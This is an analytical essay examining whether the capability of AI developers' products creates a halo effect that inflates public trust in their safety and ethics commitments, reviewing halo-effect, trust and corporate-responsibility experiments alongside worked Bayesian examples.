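# How product capability inflates public trust in AI developers' safety and ethics claims

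## The claim and the ideas behind it

A person uses a chatbot for a few weeks to draft letters and sort out a tax question, and finds it excellent. A pollster then asks whether the company that makes it puts safety before profit. The person says yes without having read the company's safety policies or knowing what tests it ran before release. They seem to have extended their good opinion of the product to the company.

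Psychologists call this kind of spread a halo effect, in which someone's judgement of one quality, or their overall impression, affects how they judge other qualities. Whether this happens with AI developers, and how strongly, is an open question. It matters because much of what these companies say they will do about safety depends on them keeping their promises.

The claim that good products inflate trust in their makers bundles together four claims, and each needs evidence of its own:

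1. Perceived capability (how good people think a developer's AI product is at its tasks) raises their belief in the developer's good conduct, meaning what it actually does about safety and ethics.
2. The rise is bigger than the facts support.
3. The excess belief weakens the penalty, in lost customers or reputation, that the developer pays for bad conduct.
4. Voluntary commitments are therefore worth less, since the fear of that penalty is a large part of what makes them believable.

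Any of the four claims could be false even if the earlier ones are true. People might believe that the developers of impressive products are more careful, and be right. They might overrate those developers and still abandon them at the first scandal, perhaps more angrily for having trusted them. A company might also keep its promises for reasons that have little to do with the public, such as staff who would quit if it didn't. The claims also differ in how hard they are to test. To test the first, an experimenter can show people a better or a worse product and see whether their opinion of the maker changes. Testing the second requires an independent measure of how developers behave.

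### The halo effect, true and illusory

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike gave the halo effect its classic description in 1920, based on army officers' ratings of their men. Thorndike wrote that raters were "unable to treat an individual as a compound of separate qualities" (quoted in Smith, Read and López-Rodríguez, *Consumer Perceptions of Corporate Social Responsibility*, 2010). An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, explains that judges tend to rate people they like high on every favourable ability and people they dislike low on all of them. Ratings of unrelated abilities then come out highly correlated.

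Some good qualities do go together, though, so a correlation between ratings is not in itself an error. Smith and colleagues therefore follow an older distinction, from research on workplace ratings, between true and illusory halo. True halo is the part of a perceived link between two qualities that matches a real correlation between them, and illusory halo is the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that product quality and careful conduct correlate at .2 across AI developers (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), while the public's ratings of the two correlate at .6. Then .2 of the perceived link is true halo and .4 is illusory, and only the illusory part counts as inflated trust. The person with the chatbot could be partly right, since thorough safety testing and good products both take money and skilled staff.

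Researchers have found it difficult, even in the laboratory, to separate a real correlation between qualities from an illusory one. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* (1988), people watched and rated sets of videotapes that varied widely in how strongly the rated qualities were correlated. Only extreme differences in the true correlation produced reliable differences in the perceived one, and the raters overestimated the correlation only when the true one was small. If that carries over to AI companies, how much people overestimate the link between capability and conduct depends heavily on how strong the real link is, and they may not overestimate a strong link at all.

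Five years later, the review *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) went further and proposed a moratorium on using halo measures as outcomes in applied research, partly because studies had so often failed to separate true halo from illusory halo. The two are at least as hard to separate in public opinion of AI developers, because outsiders see little of the developers' conduct and so have little to compare that opinion with.

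### Why low trust does not rule out a halo

A halo is the difference between what people believe about a developer when its product impresses them and what they would have believed if it hadn't. There can therefore be a halo even though surveys often find that only a minority of people trust AI companies. Suppose 20% of people would say a company puts safety first if its chatbot were mediocre, and 30% say so when the chatbot is excellent. The halo is ten percentage points, although trust is low in both cases. Trust could also be high without a halo, if 80% of people trusted a company and would have done so whatever its chatbot was like.

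Smith and colleagues built their experiments around a difference of this sort. They had 165 students at a French university read about an invented printer manufacturer. Some read only a basic description of the firm, while others also read about one good deed, such as a scheme for recycling cartridges or free child care at every plant. All then judged how likely various statements about the firm were to be true, including that it was "willing to accept lower profits to ensure a clean environment", which is similar to the pollster's question. The halo was the difference between the two groups' judgments.

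A good deed raised the firm's ratings within its own area (environment, employees, customers or local community) in all four cases. It raised ratings in other areas only when the deed was child care. In a second study, with 520 students and more striking deeds, 34 of 36 scores in areas the deed had not touched were higher than the comparison group's. But all 36 scores were compared with the same group, so if those students happened to be slightly negative about companies, every score would look high. Eight of the 36 differences were individually significant under a test that corrects for multiple comparisons.

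So people do infer what they don't know about a company from the little they do know. But these students inferred one kind of good conduct from another, while the chatbot user infers good conduct from good engineering, which is a bigger leap.

### Ability, integrity and benevolence

The standard account of what makes someone seem trustworthy shows how long. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor it. Three judgements about the other party feed into that willingness:

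- Ability is having the skills to get things done in some particular domain.
- Integrity is keeping to principles that the person doing the trusting finds acceptable. A firm that pursued profit at all costs, with perfect consistency, would fail this test for most people.
- Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person doing the trusting, aside from any profit motive.

The quality of a chatbot is evidence of ability. Whether its maker puts safety before profit is a question about integrity and benevolence.

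Mayer and colleagues hold that the three can vary independently, although they are not unrelated. Their example is a would-be mentor at work. A mentor who knows the profession and the company inside out is able to help a junior colleague, but that only makes help possible. The same mentor might use a confessed mistake in the company's interest, at the junior's expense. Ability is also narrower than it looks, because it belongs to a domain: a superb technical analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. By the same reasoning, skill at building language models need not bring skill at testing them for dangers, let alone a willingness to delay a launch when a test goes badly. (Mayer and colleagues were writing about one person trusting another inside an organisation, so applying their scheme to the public's view of a distant company stretches it somewhat.)

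Each session with a chatbot tells users something about the company's ability and almost nothing about its benevolence or integrity. Online discussion of AI fits this pattern. Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, collected 230,576 Reddit posts about generative AI and had people label a sample of them. Among the roughly 880 labelled posts that expressed trust, most annotators identified competence as a reason for it in 747, benevolence in 61 and integrity in 58.

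Those numbers could mean that people who praise a chatbot's competence never form a view of anyone's integrity, so there is nothing for a halo effect to influence until a pollster asks. Or they may form a view and not write it down. The posts don't show which is true, and they are mostly about the AI rather than its maker. Posts that did rest on a view of the companies responsible more often expressed distrust.

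Finding that people who rate an AI as clever also rate it as honest and caring does not show that its capability causes that trust. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found such links among users' opinions. But randomly giving some users an assistant that displayed three functions instead of one did not reliably raise any of the three trust judgements.

### Trust in an AI system and trust in its developer

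So far, "trust" could have meant trust in the chatbot or trust in the company. In *Who to Trust, How and Why*, Duenser and Douglas (2023) separate people's reliance on a technology from their trust or distrust of its supplier, and call this the duality of trust. Someone may dislike a company's values and still use its product because it has worked well so far or because an employer requires it. Heavy use of a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that its users think well of the developer.

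It also helps to be specific about what people are trusting the AI or the company to do. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, treat all trust in AI as trust that a particular "contract" will hold, and they insist on stating the contract explicitly. "The answers will be correct" is a different contract from "the company will not release a model that fails its safety tests," and a thousand correct answers are weak evidence for the second.

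Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, who work for an AI developer themselves (Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind), argue in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (2024) that an assistant deserves trust if it can do its job and is aligned with the user's values and interests. They take alignment to include both integrity and benevolence. The developer therefore needs both the competence to build such an assistant and the motives and commitments to do so. In their example, a user thinks of a holiday-booking assistant as a trusted friend, but it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access. The assistant might be a pleasure to use, but the developer's motives are at fault. The user can't easily detect this because the developer, unlike the user, knows what the system optimises for and what safety checks it went through.

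Researchers use the term "trust transfer" for trust that passes between a company and its product. Most of the research has looked at trust passing from company to product. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) cites earlier evidence that customers' trust in a firm influences their trust in its service chatbot, and suggests that trust in a university may likewise influence trust in its chatbot. The halo effect examined here runs from product to company. Trust transfer could also work in this direction, since Duenser and Douglas describe it as a process in which a person who trusts one thing may come to trust another that they see is connected to it. But because trust can pass in either direction, surveys are hard to interpret. If people who admire a chatbot also trust its maker, either attitude may have produced the other.

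### Voluntary commitments and safety frameworks

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise about its conduct, which no law requires it to make or keep. The best-known example in AI is the set of promises that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made to the White House in July 2023. One was to have insiders and outsiders test their systems for security risks before release. Manzini and colleagues note that trust was among the principles behind the commitments.

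A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing its models for severe dangers and on what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and has since revised it. The first version covered four kinds of danger: cyberattacks; help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; persuasion; and models acting on their own. Under it, OpenAI would grade each danger from low to critical and release a model only if every grade was medium or below with safeguards in place. A framework is more detailed than a general promise to be careful, so outsiders can at least ask whether the company followed its own rule.

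Manzini and colleagues draw on a distinction between confidence and trust that shows what is unusual about such promises. A patient who knows nothing of a hospital's motives can still rely on it, because professional norms, certification and law hold its staff to standards. Some philosophers call this confidence, and consider it better than trust when the other side may have competing interests. A purely voluntary commitment offers a similar assurance, but nothing outside the company enforces it. Duenser and Douglas raise the same problem with published AI ethics principles, which may do little to justify trust unless someone can penalise a developer for ignoring them. Where the law sets no penalty, any penalty has to come mostly from customers, employees, investors and voters who notice a broken promise and hold it against the company.

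## Why skill might raise or lower belief in good conduct

How strongly people react to a broken promise may depend on what they thought of the company beforehand, and a good product could raise or lower that opinion. Research on how people judge individuals, groups and companies suggests three mechanisms that would raise belief in a skilled developer's good conduct and three that would lower it. Several could affect the same person at once.

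### How a good product could raise belief

The simplest mechanism is a general good impression. Someone enjoys using a chatbot and comes to feel good about the company, and that feeling affects how they judge everything else about it, including things that have nothing to do with software.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed that how people feel about someone can change how they judge his looks and accent. They had 118 students at the University of Michigan watch a seven-minute interview with a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a marked accent. Half saw him play a warm and respectful teacher, and the other half saw him play a cold one, who said he gave weekly quizzes because he couldn't otherwise trust students to do the reading. A substantial majority of the first group found his physical appearance appealing, while a substantial majority of the second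 found it irritating. Opinions of his accent also differed between the groups. When 34 other students watched the tapes with the sound off, they rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same in both versions, so what he said had made the difference.

These students could see the man's face and hear his accent. Nisbett and Wilson therefore distinguish a weak halo effect, in which people guess at qualities they know little about, from a strong one, in which an overall impression distorts their view of qualities they have enough information to judge. The weak version is enough to explain why a chatbot user who has never read a safety policy assumes the company behaves well. Under the strong version, the same user could read about a failed safety test and still judge the company leniently.

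The students were also unaware of the effect. Most of those asked said that liking or disliking the instructor had not changed their ratings. Students who saw the cold version tended to reverse cause and effect, believing that his accent and mannerisms had made them like him less. Asking people why they trust an AI developer is therefore unlikely to reveal a halo effect.

*Tests of three causal models of halo rater error* (Lance, LaPointe and Fisicaro, 1994) found that the most defensible explanation of halo in ratings is that a rater's general impression colours their judgement of each quality. The other two explanations were that one prominent quality colours the others, and that raters fail to tell the qualities apart. But Nisbett and Wilson varied how likeable a person was, not how skilled. A capable but charmless product might not create the warm feeling that the general impression mechanism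 needs.

A person could also reach the same conclusion by inference, without any warm feeling. Diners who can't see a restaurant's kitchen judge it by the dining room. Similarly, a user who can't see how a developer behaves may judge its conduct by its product, assuming that good products and good conduct tend to go together. In *Should Consumers Use the Halo to Form Product Evaluations?*, Boatwright, Kalra and Zhang (2008) defend this habit, which psychologists had treated as an error. They argue that using the halo is rational when information about a quality is missing or hard to judge, because it lowers the risk of a bad estimate.

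The third mechanism is a belief that an organisation good at one thing is good at everything. People reason that a company that can build an excellent model must be well run, and that a well-run company will also test properly for dangers. *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance* (Rosenzweig, 2007) describes how readily observers think this way about business. In the late 1990s they praised the network equipment maker Cisco for its strategy, its handling of acquisitions and its attention to customers. After the technology bubble burst they faulted it on all three, although in Rosenzweig's judgement the company had not really changed. He argues that qualities such as leadership and culture are vague, so people judge them by something concrete, usually financial results. A developer's "safety culture" is at least as hard for outsiders to observe, so they may judge it by the chatbot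 they use every day.

Rosenzweig also describes experiments by Barry Staw in which people worked in groups and were then told that their group had done well or badly, although the groups had performed about equally. Those told that their group had done well remembered more cohesion, better communication and more openness to change than those told it had done badly.

However, good strategy, communication and execution are all forms of competence. Someone can admire Cisco's acquisitions without believing that Cisco is honest. This mechanism should therefore strengthen the belief that a developer tests its models well more than the belief that it would hold back a model that failed.

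### How it could lower belief

People sometimes treat skill and warmth as a trade-off, for example by assuming that a brilliant surgeon is cold. They apply similar stereotypes to organisations. Aaker, Vohs and Mogilner (2010), in *Nonprofits Are Seen as Warm and For-Profits as Competent*, found that consumers saw nonprofits as warmer than businesses but less competent.

The trade-off seems to depend on comparison. *The Dimensional Compensation Model*, a review by Yzerbyt, describes studies in which people who learned that one of two groups was more capable judged it less warm. People who judged a group on its own showed a slight halo effect, rating a more capable group as warmer. Canada, for example, seemed more competent than warm to people who had just rated Brazil, but more warm than competent to people who had just rated Japan. So a survey about one AI company might find a halo effect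 where one that compares two companies finds a trade-off.

This trade-off may not carry over to AI developers' conduct. Part of Yzerbyt's explanation is that members of a low-status group claim warmth to protect their self-esteem, while members of a high-status group concede it to avoid seeming prejudiced. Neither motive has much to do with comparing two software companies, although people who belonged to neither group made the same trade-off.

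A bigger problem is that the "warmth" ratings covered traits such as being sociable and caring, which are close to benevolence. Yzerbyt leaves open whether the trade-off extends to morality, which is closer to integrity. It doesn't extend to every good quality, since Yzerbyt, Kervyn de Meerendré and Judd found a halo when they asked about a group's healthiness. If people see safety testing, like healthiness, as a good quality that has little to do with being nice, a capable developer could gain from the comparison.

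An excellent product can also make a company look greedy, because it suggests that the company is successful and makes large profits, and many people assume that large profits come at someone's expense. In *Anti-Profit Beliefs*, Bhattacharjee, Dana and Baron (2017) found across seven studies that people see profit as necessarily in conflict with the good of society.

People are also suspicious of companies to begin with. *Profit-Fueled Corporate Cynicism* (Barcellos and Emett, 2025) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,225 US adults, who thought on average that about half of all public companies commit financial misreporting and other misconduct every year, far above documented rates. Barcellos and Emett attribute part of this cynicism to dislike of the profit motive, and they found less cynicism when companies professed goals beyond profit. A voluntary safety commitment professes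 such a goal, so it may offset some of the suspicion that a developer's success attracts.

The last mechanism is more specific to AI, whose capability can itself frighten people. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a 2025 review of public attitudes, lists loss of control among people's main concerns about AI. One global survey it cites found that people were uncomfortable with devices that seemed autonomous or intrusive, such as smart locks and emotion detectors. In another survey, 12% of respondents feared catastrophic outcomes.

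People can fear a technology without thinking badly of the company that makes it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a study of US opinion, treats the perceived risk of AI and trust in AI companies as separate attitudes and examines how they are related. Fear could turn into distrust in two ways. People might think that only a reckless company would build a technology so dangerous, or they might think the company is as careful as ever but that the same amount of care is no longer enough. Only the first is a belief that the developer behaves badly, and a pollster who asks whether AI companies "do enough" about safety can't tell which view respondents hold.

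### When the inference is justified

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the amount by which a good product should change someone's mind. Imagine 100 AI developers (all the numbers here are invented). Forty keep their safety commitments and 60 don't. Half of the keepers have a top model, which makes 20 companies, and so do 40% of the non-keepers, which makes 24. Of the 44 developers with a top model, then, 20 are keepers:

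20 / (20 + 24) ≈ 45%

If someone knows only that a developer has a top model, their confidence that the developer keeps its commitments should rise from 40% to about 45%. The rise is small because developers that don't keep their commitments are nearly as likely to have a top model as those that do.

Suppose a person wrongly thinks that 70% of keepers and only 30% of non-keepers have a top model. They picture 28 keepers and 18 non-keepers at the top, so their belief that a developer with a top model is a keeper rises by 21 points to 28 / (28 + 18), or about 61%. About 5 of those points are true halo, because they reflect a real difference between the two kinds of developer, and the other 15 or so are illusory.

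This person would have done better to ignore the product, since 40% is closer to the right answer than 61%. That limits Boatwright and colleagues' defence of the halo. If someone predicts a hidden quality from a visible one in proportion to the correlation they believe in, they can exaggerate the correlation and still be more accurate than if they ignored the visible quality, as long as the believed correlation is less than twice the true one. (With both qualities in standard units, a true correlation of r and a believed one of b, the average squared error is 1 − 2br + b². Ignoring the visible quality gives an error of 1, so predicting from it does worse once b is greater than 2r.)

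The exaggeration also hurts developers with weaker products. Given the true shares, learning that a developer does not have a top model should lower belief in its good conduct from 40% to about 36%, but the mistaken person's belief drops to 22%. An experimenter who showed some people a top product and others a mediocre one would therefore expect a gap in belief of about 10 points if everyone reasoned correctly from the true shares, and about 39 points if everyone made the mistake. Only the part of the gap beyond 10 points would be illusory halo.

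Even people who have the shares right can trust a developer too much if they count the same evidence repeatedly. A user who learns that a model is excellent has learned one fact about its developer, and ten more good sessions mostly confirm that fact. If the user treated those sessions as ten independent signs of good conduct, each as strong as the original fact, their belief in the developer's good conduct would rise from 40% to 86%.

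A belief can be inflated in this sense and still be too cynical. Suppose a person thinks that only 20% of developers keep their commitments, when 40% do. Correct reasoning from that starting point would give a developer with a top model a 24% chance of keeping its commitments, but reasoning from the exaggerated shares gives 37%. The illusory halo adds about 13 points and moves the person closer to the true chance of 45%, which they still underestimate.

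In *Stereotypes*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016) offer an explanation for why someone might believe in a 70–30 split when the truth is 50–40. They propose that people judging a group give too much weight to whatever most distinguishes it from some other group. They measure distinctiveness by dividing how common a trait is in one group by how common it is in the other. For example, people think of Florida's residents as elderly because the over-65s are the age group in which Florida differs most from the rest of the United States, though only about 17% of Floridians are that old.

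Among the imaginary developers, keepers are 1.25 times as likely as non-keepers to have a top model (50% against 40%), and non-keepers are 1.2 times as likely to lack one (60% against 50%). Top models therefore come to mind too easily when people think of keepers, and weaker models when they think of non-keepers, so people overestimate the gap between the two groups. Bordalo and colleagues do not assume a particular strength of overweighting. If people weighted each share by the square of its ratio, they would believe that 69% of keepers and 23% of non-keepers have top models, an even wider gap than in the example.

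The distortion tends to be worst when the groups are much alike. But Bordalo and colleagues note that many studies have found beliefs about race and gender to be roughly accurate, while beliefs about age and politics are more often exaggerated. Their theory also starts from a real difference that people remember, but most people have never learned how AI developers' conduct varies.

If careful testing slows companies down, keepers might instead be less likely to have a top model. If the shares were swapped, so that 40% of keepers and 50% of non-keepers had one, learning that a developer has a top model should lower belief that it is a keeper from 40% to about 35%. Any rise in belief would then be an error. Only audits of the developers can show which way the correlation runs.

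### Why product quality and safety partly overlap

A developer's skill and its good conduct are probably at least somewhat correlated. Some qualities make an AI system both more useful and safer, such as following instructions accurately and not inventing drug doses. A user who sees that reliability is directly observing part of the system's safety. Skilled engineers are also better able to find dangerous flaws, and a company whose product sells well can afford to hire people to look for them.

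Money may be linked to good conduct outside AI too. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes research in which more profitable companies tended to do more for the environment and give more to charity. That runs against the suspicion of profit that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found. But it doesn't show that profit caused this behavior, and giving to charity is different from keeping a promise.

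How well a product's capability predicts its maker's conduct depends on which conduct people are judging. Testing a model for its ability to help with cyberattacks takes skill and money, so a capable company probably does have an advantage in keeping a commitment to do it. Keeping a commitment not to release a model that fails the test requires a willingness to give up revenue. Skill contributes little to that, and a company with a leading product may have more revenue to lose by waiting. A reliable chatbot is therefore better evidence that its maker employs good testers than that the maker would act on their findings.

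### What happens when people know the conduct

Product quality should change people's beliefs about a developer's conduct less once they have better evidence. Suppose a developer's record on past commitments is nine times as likely if it keeps its promises as if it doesn't. Seeing that record should raise people's belief that it keeps its promises from 40% to 86%. Learning afterwards that the developer has a top model should add two to three percentage points, about half of what it would add if they knew nothing else. This assumes that the product carries no information about the record itself. If people knew for certain whether the developer keeps its promises, the product should add nothing. In practice it might still add a little, because keeping a promise about next year also takes staff and money.

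An experimenter can test this by showing people either a good or a mediocre product and giving half of each group a full account of the company's conduct. If people were using the product as a clue to that conduct, its effect on their judgment should be much smaller among those who got the account. If the effect stays large, those people are showing Nisbett and Wilson's strong halo effect, which is much harder to defend as reasonable because they no longer need the clue.

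The account of the company's conduct has to be clear. Nisbett and Wilson point out that "impetuous" brings to mind different behaviour in a friendly person than in a hostile one. Similarly, "the company delayed publishing its test results" could suggest thoroughness in a firm people admire and concealment in one they don't. If an effect appears when the record is vague, it shows only that people fill in gaps. It would also be useful to test both good and bad records. In an earlier experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, male students marked an essay more generously when they believed an attractive woman had written it, especially when the essay was poor. If capability works like attractiveness, it would help a developer most when its record is bad.

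The economics paper *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) describes a second test, in which people acted as employers and made wage offers to workers after seeing short profiles. They offered Americans less than Indians, although the two groups did equally well at the task. When asked what they expected, the employers wrongly believed that the Americans did much worse, which suggests the lower offers didn't simply come from dislike. After seeing the true averages, they changed their offers in the direction that corrected the mistake.

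The same steps would work for AI developers. Researchers would ask people what share of keepers and of non-keepers they think have top models, compare the answers with the real shares, and then reveal the real shares. People who were merely misinformed should come down from 61% towards 45%. Those who stayed at 61% would have some other reason for their belief, such as a general liking for the company. The real shares would be difficult to get, because someone would need to have checked which developers kept their commitments.

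### What each mechanism predicts

The six mechanisms predict different patterns, which makes it possible to tell them apart.

| Mechanism | Effect of a better product | Distinguishing result |
|---|---|---|
| General good impression | Raises belief in every kind of good conduct | The effect survives a clear record of conduct, and reaches matters unrelated to AI, such as how the company treats its cleaners |
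| Inference from product to conduct | Raises belief in whatever conduct people think goes with quality | The effect shrinks once people know the conduct, and changes when they learn the real shares |
| Belief that competent companies are competent at everything | Raises belief that the company tests well | Ratings of ability rise much more than ratings of integrity or benevolence |
| Trade-off between skill and warmth | Lowers belief that the company cares about people | The fall appears when people compare two developers and disappears when they judge one alone |
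| Success read as greed | Lowers belief in the company's motives | The fall is larger for companies that seem big and profit-driven than for nonprofits |
| Capability read as danger | Lowers belief that the company is careful enough | The fall follows displays of autonomy or hacking skill, but not better letter-writing |

Some of these effects are positive and others negative, so an average effect near zero could mean that none of the mechanisms operates or that several cancel out. For example, people might decide that the maker of a better chatbot is more skilled at testing but also greedier. Their answers to a single question about trust would then stay the same, while their answers to separate questions about ability, integrity and benevolence would show both changes.

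## Experiments on companies and their products

Psychologists and marketing researchers have often tested the halo effect by changing one thing that people know about a person or company and checking whether unrelated judgements change too. Most of them varied how kind or responsible the person or company seemed, then measured how attractive or competent people thought that person or company was. Chatbot users reason in the other direction, from a competent product to a well-behaved company, so much of the best-known evidence for the halo effect applies to them only indirectly.

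In Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, students who saw a Belgian lecturer act warmly on film liked him far more than those who saw him act coldly (5.48 against 3.18 on an eight-point scale). They also rated his looks and accent more favorably. The researchers varied his warmth but not how well he knew psychology. To learn about trust in AI developers from a similar experiment, researchers would have to film him giving a brilliant lecture and a muddled one in the same manner, then ask students whether he would keep his word.

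*When You're Hot, You're Hot!* describes an experiment that came slightly closer. Students heard in advance that a lecturer was either warm or cold, and that he was a professor of either physical education or social psychology. Those who expected a warm lecturer thought he was a more effective teacher and more sociable and humane. His subject made no difference to how they saw him, so even if they considered one subject more prestigious, that prestige did not improve their opinion of his character. However, a job title is a much weaker sign of ability than months of using a good product.

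Learning about a company's good deed can improve people's beliefs about its other conduct, but mostly about how it treats its local community. In the larger of Smith and colleagues' two studies, six of the eight individually significant differences were in ratings of the company's treatment of the community. One was about the environment, one was about employees, and none were about customers. One scenario, in which a fast-food chain served salad, fruit and juice by default, raised ratings of the chain's behaviour towards both the community and the environment. Caring about the community may be vague enough that almost any good deed counts towards it. The belief that an AI developer "puts safety first" could be just as easy to influence.

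In the smaller study, one group of students read about a purely commercial initiative instead of a good deed. They rated the firm's overall social responsibility about the same as students who had read only a basic description. This is weak evidence against the idea that business success makes a firm seem more ethical, because a commercial initiative is not the same as an excellent product, and because the overall rating may have been hard to shift with a single paragraph of text. Three of the four good deeds didn't noticeably raise it either.

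### From good conduct to good products

In *Doing Well by Doing Good*, Chernev and Blair (2015) asked whether a company's charitable giving makes its products seem to work better. Of 44 senior managers they surveyed, 86% thought it would make no difference.

In one experiment, 56 people on an executive course tasted a red wine and read a card describing the winery. Half of them also read that the winery gave 10% of its sales revenue to the American Heart Association. This half rated the taste at 5.07 out of 9 on average, against 4.36 for the rest. The difference came from people who said they knew little about wine, and the donations had no effect on the ratings of self-described connoisseurs.

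This result is tentative. The estimated effect was about 1.9 times its standard error (a measure of how much such an estimate varies by chance), and researchers usually require about 2.0 when an effect could be positive or negative.

In other experiments, Chernev and Blair tested what weakens the effect. In one, 236 people recruited online compared photographs of a man's scalp before and after a hair-loss treatment. The researchers had first asked some of them what they thought of companies that donate for moral reasons, and others about companies that donate for publicity. Among those asked about moral reasons, people who read that the manufacturer gave 20% of its revenue to charity rated the hair growth at 5.08 out of 7, compared with 4.70 for people who did not read this. Among those asked about publicity, reading about the donations made no reliable difference.

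A further 194 people judged a tooth-whitening product from two pictures one shade apart. News of the company's donations to the children's charity UNICEF raised the product's rating from 3.32 to 4.06 out of 7 when it seemed to come from an independent news organisation, but had no reliable effect when it seemed to come from the company's own advertisement.

In the last experiment, 77 executives all read that a maker of scanning software gave 3% of its profits to a cancer charity. They thought the software sharpened text more when the company gave out of conviction (4.62) than when it gave for its image (3.53). This difference appeared only among executives who felt it was important for companies to give back to society.

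Chernev and Blair conclude that the halo is moral: people approve of the company, and their approval changes what they see and taste. A donation made for publicity costs just as much but didn't have this effect, which suggests that people weren't taking a large donation as a sign that the company was rich and therefore good at its job. People had the wine and the photographs in front of them, so this looks more like Nisbett and Wilson's strong halo effect than like guesswork, although the connoisseurs' results suggest that expertise protects against it.

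Bad conduct seems to have the opposite effect. In *It Leaves a Bad Taste in Your Mouth*, Green, Peloza and colleagues (2023) found across three experiments that learning about a company's irresponsible behaviour made its food taste worse to people.

Much of this research uses a distinction from *The Company and the Product* (Brown and Dacin, 1997). Brown and Dacin separated what people know about a company's ability to make products from what they know about its corporate social responsibility (CSR), roughly what it does for society or the environment beyond its legal duties. In three studies, including one on well-known companies and one with shoppers in a mall, they found that what people knew about a company could influence their opinion of its new products, and that the two kinds of knowledge could have different effects. Because they treated ability and responsibility as separate causes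 of people's opinions of the product, their studies were not designed to show whether a company's ability makes people think it more responsible.

Sen and Bhattacharya (2001), in *Does Doing Good Always Lead to Doing Better?*, explain that responsibility worked indirectly in Brown and Dacin's studies, by improving people's overall opinion of the company. They also argue that people see responsibility, more than ability, as a guide to a company's character. If so, people might infer less about a company's character from its good products than about its products from its good character. Even the inference from character to products isn't dependable, since they found that good deeds can sometimes make people less willing to buy.

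### Experiments that run from ability to conduct

At least two experiments have varied what people learned about a company's ability and then measured how responsible they thought the company was. Neither found a halo effect, but testing for one was not the main purpose of either study, and both were weak tests.

Kim (2011), in *Transferring Effects of CSR Strategy on Consumer Responses*, showed 301 US adults a message about the electronics company Motorola or the cereal maker Kellogg. The message described the company's products and expertise, its good works, or both. Before and after reading it, people used seven-point scales to rate the company's ability, including product quality and innovation, and its responsibility in areas such as charity, the environment and public health.

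| Average rating | Ability | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| All participants, before any message | 4.64 | 3.91 |
| After the ability message | 5.12 | 4.20 |
| After the responsibility message | 5.11 | 5.00 |
| After the combined message | 5.10 | 4.72 |

Ability ratings were as high after the responsibility message as after the ability message, which Kim took to mean that people assume a responsible company is also able. Responsibility ratings were lowest after the ability message, so Kim concluded that people don't make the reverse assumption.

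Ability ratings were almost identical after all three messages, so the experiment can't show what effect a difference in perceived ability would have. It also lacked a control group that saw no message.

The rises from the starting averages make Kim's conclusion look shakier still. After the responsibility message, responsibility was 1.09 points higher and ability 0.47 higher. After the ability message, ability was 0.48 points higher and responsibility 0.29 higher. Anyone who counts the 0.47 as a halo should count the 0.29 as one too, and it is actually the larger of the two in proportion to the rise that supposedly caused it. Or both could have come from reading any message about a company, or from answering the same questions twice. (Kim does not give starting averages for each message group, so this comparison assumes that the groups began alike.)

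Kim suggests that people expect responsible companies to make good products, but don't expect companies with good products to be responsible. A single consistent set of beliefs could produce that pattern. Suppose people believe that 20 of every 100 companies are responsible, and that 18 of those 20 make good products, as do 48 of the other 80 (these numbers are invented). Learning that a company is responsible would then raise their estimate of the chance that its products are good from 66% to 90%, while learning that its products are good would raise their estimate of the chance that it is responsible only from 20% to 27%.

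The difference arises because, in this example, good products are common and responsible companies are rare. Few companies have a leading AI model, so learning that a company has one might change people's beliefs about the company more than learning that it makes a decent breakfast cereal.

Berens, van Riel and van Rekom (2007), in *The CSR-Quality Trade-Off*, did succeed in varying perceived ability. They had 112 business students in the Netherlands read about an invented Canadian financial company. Tables like those in a consumer magazine showed that its loan advice and car insurance were either among the better or among the weaker available. The students also read either that the company checked the ethics of the businesses it invested in or that it did not, with rainforest logging as the example.

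Better services raised the students' ratings of the company's expertise by nearly two points on a seven-point scale. Their ratings of its ethics and social responsibility rose by an average of only 0.2 points, which was well within the range of chance. These ratings rose from 2.39 to 2.69 when the company did not check its investments, and from 5.30 to 5.40 when it did.

The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.6, so they don't rule out a small halo effect. The study would have needed roughly 900 students to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of 0.2 points.

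A bigger limitation is that every student had read about the company's conduct before rating it, so they had little need to infer it. The result is evidence against a large halo effect of the strong kind, but it is much weaker evidence about chatbot users who know nothing of the developer's record.

The students' intentions changed much more than their beliefs about ethics. Among those who knew that the company did not check its investments, better services raised interest in a job there from 2.46 to 4.25 and interest in its shares from 2.46 to 3.78, even though these students still rated its ethics below 3 out of 7. An excellent product can therefore reduce the penalty a company faces for bad conduct without any halo effect, because people may understand what the company did and still be willing to deal with it.

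Berens and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from an experiment by Folkes and Kamins (1999), in which product quality made no difference to people's attitude towards a firm that had behaved unethically. In their own study, Berens and colleagues avoided extreme examples of bad conduct, and they warn that their results may not apply to something like a human rights abuse. A good product might therefore protect an AI developer that publishes a safety report late, but not one whose carelessness kills people.

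### Evidence that points the other way

Experiments on profit suggest that success can make a company look worse. *Why people distrust companies that make profit* (Rotterdam School of Management, 2018) describes the first two studies by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, in which the more profit people believed a large US company made, the more harm they thought it did. They judged whole industries the same way. These were correlations, so people may have disliked a company first and then assumed it was very profitable.

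Two later studies used imaginary organisations. People thought an organisation did more harm when the researchers called it "for-profit" rather than "non-profit". When the researchers asked people to imagine running a company, most believed worse business practices would increase its profits.

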